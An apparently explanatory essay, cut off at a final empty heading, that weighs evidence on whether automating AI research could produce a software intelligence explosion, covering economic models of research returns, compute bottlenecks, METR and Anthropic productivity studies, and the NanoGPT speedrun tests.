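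Automation speeds up along with technology, and this matters because automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year would give only steady growth, as in the models of the whole economy.

### What recent data imply

Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives two returns, which both have to exceed one:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/[(1 − σ)β]

Tadepalli estimates them by comparing how fast AI has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The work AI does per unit of computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07.

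The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing. If AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. These figures imply that every doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the human-only share by about 61 percent. With σ at 0.61, the paper's central value, a cut of 24 percent would be enough.

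| | Central estimate | 95 percent range | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The simulations draw each input at random from a range of published estimates. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations, and an explosion follows. In another 37 percent, only the efficiency condition fails. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on which estimates went into the ranges.

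The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs combined. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The central value of 1.07 is an average of four estimates that differ widely. Three of them, based on the prices of openly available models, language model training, and image recognition, put efficiency growth between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth counts only improvements that help small and large models equally, and is about 9 percent a year. Efficiency returns would be about 1.26 without the fourth estimate and about 0.1 with the fourth alone. Nobody has measured AI research's position well enough to know whether it is close to the threshold.

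Returns of 1.07 would also produce only a mild acceleration. If λ is one and efficiency is growing at its recent pace when AI takes over the research, the formula for a single technology implies that growth would be roughly 40 percent faster after five years and that efficiency would become infinite after about 17. Tadepalli calls any lasting acceleration of this kind an explosion, but the definition used here also requires very large gains in a short time.

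### Task length as a stand-in for capability

The high estimate of capability returns depends on very few long tasks. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its suite would take a person eight hours or more, but it has measured human times for only five of them. Tadepalli estimates the distribution of longer tasks from 15 that took people more than four hours. Using all tasks above one hour lowers capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead, so that AI labour cannot substitute at all for missing human work, lowers them to about 1.3. The condition still holds with either change alone, but both together lower capability returns to about 0.5.

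The trend in time horizons has a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks.

Task length is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. The model assumes that an AI able to do four-hour tasks can do all shorter ones. But a senior researcher who has spent years learning to judge experiments may need only ten minutes to see that one is not worth running. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether the difficulty of a discovery such as the laws of electromagnetism can be measured in the same units of time as other work. Choosing a research direction also lacks the clear scope and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. The capability estimate is therefore more convincing for engineering and well-specified experiments than for research as a whole.

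Listing the tasks and checking each one would be better. The research organisation Epoch AI has published a first list of AI research tasks, in six categories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) reports how much of the company's own research AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Claude led about 26 percent of that work in August but did none of it fully autonomously. So capability at Anthropic was either about a quarter or close to zero, depending on whether a task still counts as human when a person only supervises it.

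### The missing experiments

The model includes the computing used for inference to run AI researchers but leaves out the computing used for experiments, which could limit progress however much thinking AI supplies. How much this matters depends on the problem. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, observes that if good ideas are scattered at random, cleverer researchers don't help because ideas can only be found by testing them. If good ideas follow a pattern, intelligence can replace many of the tests.

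Counting experimental computing as research effort partly corrects this. Effort has then grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8, below the threshold. Tadepalli includes this faster growth at the top of the range for research effort, but the model still cannot represent a shortage of experiments that AI labour cannot overcome.

### Picking the low apples

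Tadepalli assumes that more AI labour always adds something to research, even if the benefit shrinks. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest that AI may simply run out of improvements it is able to find. They compare it to a cheap robot that quickly clears the low branches of an apple tree while people can reach the whole tree. In slightly different notation from theirs,

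apples left = h·e^(−p·x − q·y) + (1 − h)·e^(−p·x),

where h is the share of apples within AI's reach, x and y are spending on people and on AI, and p and q measure how fast each finds apples.

Suppose AI can reach 40 percent of the apples and finds them five times as fast as people for the same money. On a small budget, AI picks 16 percent of the apples and people pick 10 percent. With ten times the budget, AI picks 40 percent and people pick 63 percent. By then, running the AI longer or running more copies adds almost nothing. The best plan is to use AI first and then go back to paying people, who keep making progress at their old proportional rate. Each new model that can reach more apples produces a jump, after which progress returns to the human pace.

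Progress can still sustain itself in this model if the apples are dense enough. Suppose extending AI's reach by one point lets it pick another 2 percent of the apples, and each extra percent picked extends the next model's reach by 0.6 points. Each generation gains 1.2 times as much reach as the one before. If the apples thin out so that one more point adds only 1 percent, each gain is just 0.6 times the last and progress fades.

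METR (2026) looked for this pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each one percent improvement. METR gave AI agents the record-holding code from March 2026 and tracked how much they improved it as they spent more. Humans became more cost-effective than the agents once spending passed a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,000 depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant improvements.

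These amounts are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that had gone into the contest, but The Decoder notes that METR did not test the newest models. The difficulty of the problems agents can solve can also increase quickly. Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao describing AI as "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in mathematics before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The apple-picking model explains why agents stall, but it does not predict how difficult a problem the next generation will be able to solve.

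Even a real acceleration might not last if AI can improve only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them. Overall efficiency doubles, but any further gains have to come from the other process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that controls the chips already gets half of their possible performance, perfecting it can only double the speed.

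### Choosing problems and judging results

Tasks are most likely to stay human when it is hard to say what a good answer looks like. Anthropic describes people's remaining advantage as research taste and judgement, which means deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. By October 2026, METR had looked inside Anthropic and, according to Globaia's summary, concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

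Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that AI writes so much of the code, and that its staff have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

Anthropic argues that progress would still compound even if AI never acquires research taste. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

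Tadepalli's model gives a rough test of this argument. Suppose people permanently keep 5 percent of research tasks and all the human researchers move to them. However much AI labour the company has, total research can rise to at most 20 times what people could do alone if σ is zero, 72 times if it is 0.3, and about 2,200 times if it is 0.61. The gain could be enormous, but because it is capped, progress would eventually slow again as ideas got harder to find. Anthropic's argument supports a large speed-up more strongly than indefinite acceleration.

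AI could also become better than any person at choosing research directions. In the model, this only raises efficiency on one task, so the model may understate how much superhuman judgement would speed up everything else.

### Research that AI could do and research it is allowed to do

Companies might keep people in charge of research that AI could do just as well and as cheaply, because they want someone to answer for mistakes or because a regulator requires it. In the model, a task reserved for people has the same effect as one that AI cannot do. If a company required human approval for 5 percent of its research work, the limits of 20 to 2,200 times would also apply.

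Competition makes such rules hard to keep. A company might even give AI work that it does slightly worse than people, if the extra speed made up for it. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers did the same in a way everyone could verify, but it thinks a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. Verification would also be difficult, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

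Tadepalli suggests that governments that want to prevent an explosion could slow efficiency progress, because that is probably the condition closer to failing. At the central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent would be enough. But the plausible range runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator could not tell whether such a limit was necessary or had worked.

Public opposition could also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance caused at least 20 American data centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Such resistance would slow growth that depends on new chips, but not a software intelligence explosion.

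### Conditions that researchers could test

Human researchers would no longer limit AI research if the following were true:

- The computing needed for a fixed set of research tasks falls faster than total research effort grows, with experiments included in the effort.
- Each doubling of cumulative research effort removes at least a quarter of the work that only people can do. If σ is close to zero, it has to remove half.
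- AI agents keep finding improvements more cheaply than people do, however large the budget.
- Without human help, each generation of AI improves the next by more than the last generation did.
- Research directions chosen by AI lead to results at least as good as those chosen by experienced researchers, when the judges don't know who chose them.
- Companies let AI start large experiments and act on the results without waiting for human approval.

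## Measured strength of the feedback loop

AI companies have not published most of the numbers needed to tell whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration. Outside researchers have estimated them from published models, staff counts, wages and the price of chips. Depending on the inputs, the estimated strength of the feedback loop ranges from about a tenth of the required level to slightly above it.

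### How quickly ideas run out

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared research effort with technical progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the 2020 study as showing that steady progress in these industries took an ever-growing amount of research. But the size of the effect varies enormously. If λ is one, the economy-wide r of about one third means that each doubling of technology makes the next one percent improvement eight times as hard to find. In semiconductors, where r is about 5, a doubling makes it only 15 percent harder.

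For software, r seems to be closer to the threshold of one. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who made the Stockfish estimate, examined the question in 2024. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes their evidence as imperfect and mixed, but consistent with an r above one.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked the same question about AI. They compared the recent pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of researchers. Software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, so r is probably above one. They concluded that AI able to do all AI research could produce dramatically better successors within months, even without more chips.

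With steady progress, r is the ratio of those two growth rates. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. If staff double each year, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If they triple, r is 1.

Staff counts leave out chips, however, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the growth of researchers, computing for experiments and inference, weighting each by its share of research spending. If staff grew 2.4-fold a year and chips made up half of research effort, r would fall from 1.26 to 1.06.

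The ratio of the two growth rates can also underestimate r. If algorithmic progress is speeding up, the extra research has not yet had its full effect, so the true r is higher.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it much as economists infer total factor productivity. They subtract the part of the rise in AI capabilities that is due to extra computing and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Any error in the computing figures therefore carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress. Those figures have become less reliable since 2024 because companies disclose little about how they train their models.

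Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that efficiency triples each year in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues list two later estimates of growth across the whole development process, 3.5-fold a year from Parker Whitfill and colleagues in 2025 and tenfold a year from Anson Ho in 2026. Over five years, algorithms would become 243 times as efficient with threefold annual growth and 100,000 times as efficient with tenfold annual growth.

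There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the gains depend on model size. Cunningham and colleagues give their estimates for pretraining as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. An economist who measured progress with small models would therefore find much less than one who used the largest.

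The disagreement is over whether better algorithms cut the computing a model needs by the same fraction at every size, or by a much larger fraction in large models than in small ones. Ho and colleagues tested for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. When they assumed that all algorithmic progress was of this kind, their equations predicted the data about as well as equations with no algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless consider the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues conclusive.

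Scale matters for a software intelligence explosion because the stock of chips is fixed. In the usual model, capability is C = A·T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computing. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) · T.

If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000 in either model. Raising A to 1,000 multiplies capability by ten in the usual model, but in the extreme case it has no effect until the company gets more chips. Gundlach and colleagues therefore warn that a shortage of energy or chips, or a legal limit on computing, could also slow algorithmic progress.

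Companies may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. A company that knew its supply of chips was fixed would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues think an AI system improving itself on a fixed number of chips might do the same. If so, a software explosion remains possible, but its speed is hard to predict from past progress.

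Efficiency estimates may also overstate progress at the frontier. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, acknowledges that algorithms may reduce the cost of existing capabilities faster than they create new ones. One reason is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Distillation makes AI labour cheaper, which helps research, but adds little to what the best model can do.

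### Whether thinking can replace experiments

If AI took over research on a fixed stock of chips, the supply of thinking would grow much faster than the supply of experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out how far this would hold research back. In their model, research effort comes from cognitive labour and research computing, and σ measures how easily one replaces the other. What an explosion requires depends on σ:

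- If σ is above one, r must exceed one.
- If σ is exactly one, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of computing in research effort. With γ at one half, r would have to exceed 2.
- If σ is below one, ideas would have to become easier to find as technology advances. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

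The most direct test would give research teams different amounts of labour and computing at random, but this would be expensive. Whitfill and Wu used prices instead. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if computing can easily replace labour, companies should have bought far more of it per researcher. Their equation is

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + a constant,

where K is research computing, H is the number of staff, w is their pay and p is the price of computing. If pay doubles relative to the price of computing, a σ of 0.5 implies that computing per researcher rises by 41 percent. A σ of 2.58 implies that it rises sixfold.

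The estimate of σ was 2.58, based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. At that value, a shortage of computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

A company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments, though, because results from tiny models might not carry over. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments run at close to the size of the company's best model. They estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

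Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data which version is right. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use for research, so the paper assumes that it was one third of training computing at every company in every year, a figure from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. The equation also uses training computing to explain research computing, which the paper has already set at one third of training computing, so the version's close fit to the data is less impressive than it looks.

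The one-third figure may be far off. The later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 implies a ratio of nine to one. A constant error would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

AI might also reduce the need for large experiments. If researchers can extrapolate from an experiment a thousandth the size of the final model, they can run a thousand times as many. This would loosen the limit permanently only if AI kept getting better at extrapolating. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so more could fit on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second version this doesn't help, because better algorithms enlarge the frontier model and the experiments by the same factor.

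Newer evidence counts against computing being a very tight limit. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that extra labour from AI has already made research about twice as fast, without a shortage of computing holding it back. If labour accounted for a third of research spending, the weak-link formula implies that even unlimited labour could raise research effort by only 50% at a σ of 0.5, and that doubling it would require a σ above 0.63. Davidson still thinks computing could become a bottleneck later, which is compatible with any σ between 0.63 and one.

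### Data and the cost of chips

Data could limit the loop even if algorithms and experiments did not. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of it, such as filtering out poor text before pretraining, looks like a one-time gain. Data for later stages of training is easier to expand, and AI could help produce it. Ho and colleagues are more optimistic because they find that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data. There are almost no public figures on what companies spend on data, so either view is hard to test.

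The cost of chips matters if algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Cunningham and colleagues say AI investment could "run out of GDP", meaning the economy would grow too slowly to keep paying for it. A budget that tripled every year would go from 1 percent of GDP to all of it in a little over four years. Investors now finance most of the spending, so the limit depends partly on how much they expect AI to earn.

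### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates into a single test of the loop. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of many AI tests on a common scale. The loop has three links, and its strength is their product:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability).

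They set the return to research, r, to one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They estimated the effect of algorithms on capability from the relationship between models' scores and the computing used to train them. This estimate was 6.5, which means that doubling the computing adds about 4.5 ECI points. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, an assumption that scale-dependent progress would undermine. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, makes a similar assumption and notes that without it, the same new algorithms could help companies with more computing much more than those with less.

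For the effect of capability on research effort, they had almost no evidence, so they calculated how large it would need to be. The loop sustains itself if

1 × e × 6.5 > 1,

which requires e to be above 0.15. In other words, one extra ECI point has to raise research effort by 15 percent. Algorithms then eventually become about 15 percent more efficient, which adds another ECI point, and the cycle repeats. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore have reached the threshold if switching from one to the other had made its research 15 percent more productive.

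They then made a rough estimate of the actual value. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. By 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, this gives

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9 percent per point. The strength of the loop is then 0.56, a little over half of what it needs.

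At that strength, an outside improvement worth one ECI point leads to another 0.56 points, then another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. AI would therefore more than double the long-run effect of hiring researchers or buying chips, but progress would slow if companies stopped adding them.

The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the result for the other published rates if research effort still triples each year.

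| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop at 9 percent per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year (small models, pretraining) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold (frontier models, pretraining) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

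Under the tenfold estimate, the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. But that estimate is the most recent, and research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold lately, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less.

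Spending on inference offers another way to estimate how capability affects research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from older studies that one extra ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 percent more inference. Multiplying this by inference's share of research spending gives the effect on total research effort. Even at 30 percent, inference would have to make up half of research spending for the effect to reach the 15 percent threshold, and nobody outside the companies knows the actual share.

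In a METR (2026) note, two of the authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation leaves out two kinds of feedback that would strengthen the loop. AI can make inference more efficient, which supplies more AI labour, and better AI brings in money for more chips.

### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

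AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which contribute to algorithmic research, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to keep running. The researchers think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid. Many other kinds of work lack such checks, and good training data for them may be scarce.

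Broad capabilities accelerate only if the feedback in research outweighs any decline in what better algorithms contribute to other work. Suppose the total feedback is 1.2, above the threshold of one, but each one percent gain in efficiency reduces the benefit to other work by 0.3 percent. When algorithms are ten times as efficient, they are improving 1.6 times as fast as at the start. But each further one percent gain adds only half as much to broad capabilities as it did at the start, so broad capabilities are growing about 20 percent more slowly.

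This separation might not last. A narrow system working toward better test scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in almost every field. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider the clean separation a strong simplification.

Growth spurts come from a similar imbalance within AI research. In the earlier example of two equally costly processes, a one percent efficiency gain in one of them at first raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. After AI has made that process ten times as efficient, another one percent gain raises overall efficiency by only 0.09 percent. Overall efficiency has then risen by 82 percent, but the feedback has lost more than four fifths of its strength.

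A measurement taken early in a temporary burst of growth could therefore make the loop look self-sustaining when it was about to fade. To detect this, companies would have to record which algorithms AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making inference faster, and less in designing new model architectures. Gains in both areas would make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

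### Naam's estimate and the replies to it

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to argue that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, in their own rough calculation, estimate that it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest two corrections that would produce a gap of about Naam's size. First, staff uplift applies only to human work, which is just part of research. If labour is a third of research effort and computing is the rest, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only 1.6-fold, and the loop's strength falls from 0.56 to 0.19. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger. Second, they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true uplift were twofold, the two corrections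 together would mean that the loop had to be nearly eleven times stronger.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's other reasons for doubt. AI can automate only short pieces of research, according to data from OpenAI, and faster progress takes exponentially more money and computing. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, writing in November, accept that it has accelerated but find that each further gain takes more resources. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

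An explosion is still possible if progress requires ever more research effort. In the calibration, r is one, so tripling efficiency every year requires research effort to triple every year. The loop can sustain itself if better AI supplies that extra effort. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find would count strongly against an explosion only if it showed that r was well below one.

Cunningham and colleagues also think capability's effect on research effort is increasing. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 ECI points could hide such a rise. If half of the fourfold uplift, in logarithms, came in the last four points, each of those points would have added 17 percent, just above the threshold. If labour were only a third of research effort, each would have added about 6 percent, still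 too little. A rising trend could therefore close the smaller gap quickly but would take longer to close Naam's.

Naam expects very rapid progress even without an explosion, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Both his estimate and the calibration date from September 2026. In November, METR published an assessment of research at Anthropic and guessed that AI had caused most of a recent acceleration.

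After that assessment, Davidson examined each link in the loop, and he now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour can make up for scarce computing, and overall he became moderately more inclined to expect an explosion. METR's results cannot be converted directly into a new figure to replace the 9 percent because, as Smith points out, they use Anthropic's own capability index instead of the public ECI.

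## Controlled tests of AI in research

Cunningham and colleagues based the weakest number in their calibration, the effect of better AI on research effort, on Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity. Controlled tests can check such estimates by comparing work done with AI, or by AI alone, to a human baseline. Some tests measure how much AI helps a person and others measure how well it replaces one, so the results cannot be combined into a single figure.

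### Developers who were slower with AI

The best-known test of how much AI helps a person is now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR with AI tools available from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

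Some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase even if developers don't get more done. In this study, the developers defined each task before the coin flip, and the researchers compared how long the tasks took.

Tasks took developers 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards believed that it had shortened them by 20 percent. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39 percent reduction and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

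The developers worked on projects they knew unusually well, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might help in other settings and later models might help in this one. The more lasting result is that these skilled developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 percentage points.

### Why the trial was hard to repeat

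METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task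 had taken.

METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, found some support for this in the data. AI reduced task time by 6 percent overall, but by 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Including more such tasks would have raised the average, although 12 percent is still a modest gain.

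### What technical workers report

In January 2026 METR tried to estimate time savings from records of its own staff's coding sessions. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold for seven people on the tasks for which they used Claude Code. These figures are a soft upper bound on how much AI helped them, because people choose tasks that suit AI, including some they would not otherwise have done.

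Such time savings can overstate the gain in value. Suppose a researcher spends 35 hours a week on ordinary work and five hours making charts with AI that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 75 hours instead of 40, which looks like a 1.9-fold speed-up. But if the charts are worth only as much as ten hours of ordinary work, the researcher has produced about 1.1 times as much value as in a 40-hour week of ordinary work.

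METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about value gave median gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. On one of them, respondents put the gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027.

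Several facts suggest that these answers are too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

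Developers in the 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same error, a reported twofold gain would correspond to an actual gain of about 1.3-fold. The error may well have changed, but the calculation shows that self-reported multipliers are weak evidence of actual gains.

### Contests with human experts

Other tests give AI a task to do alone, so they measure how well it can replace people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is based on how long people take to do a task. Tests of AI research usually give people a time limit or a budget instead. METR notes that on two of these tests, RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025), agents beat people on small budgets but fell behind on large ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, by 2026 models generally did better on optimisation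 problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours, but they still failed most complex debugging problems.

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The results show rapid progress at a well-defined task, but the starting code left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns that the figure does not represent a real-world training speed-up.

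Anthropic also gave agents a whole AI safety research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, a 40-hour week for both researchers would cost $12,000, so the difference in budget does not explain the agents' better result. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

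Automatic scoring can also make AI look more useful than it is. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard software benchmark.

### Choosing the next step

The tests so far provide little evidence about research judgement, because people chose the goal. To study it, Anthropic looked through real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

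The best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researchers went wrong, so these results do not show that Claude had better judgement than they did. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent. With win rates of 64 and 20 percent, Claude would make the better choice half the time only if researchers went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions.

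Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge compared a real outcome with an imagined one. The test therefore does not measure how well the models help or replace a person. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone, because it compares models on the same decisions.

### What agents add to well-optimised code

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test than Anthropic's optimisation task because people had already made the code about 30 times as fast. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent.

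METR let each of six agents spend up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of their ideas good enough to adopt, but those ideas accounted for only 50 to 60 percent of the speed-up. One rejected idea was to stop training as soon as the model first reached the target score. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", but especially liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found.

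The horizon depends heavily on the cost of human work. METR estimated this cost at $2,500, based on two interviews and an AI judge's reading of the code.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison also slightly favours the humans, because their figure covers only labour, while experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' costs. METR expects a more efficient set-up would make the agents cheaper without greatly increasing the best speed-up they could find.

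METR's test measures how well agents can replace people. A person working with an agent might do better than either alone, but METR did not test such teams.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

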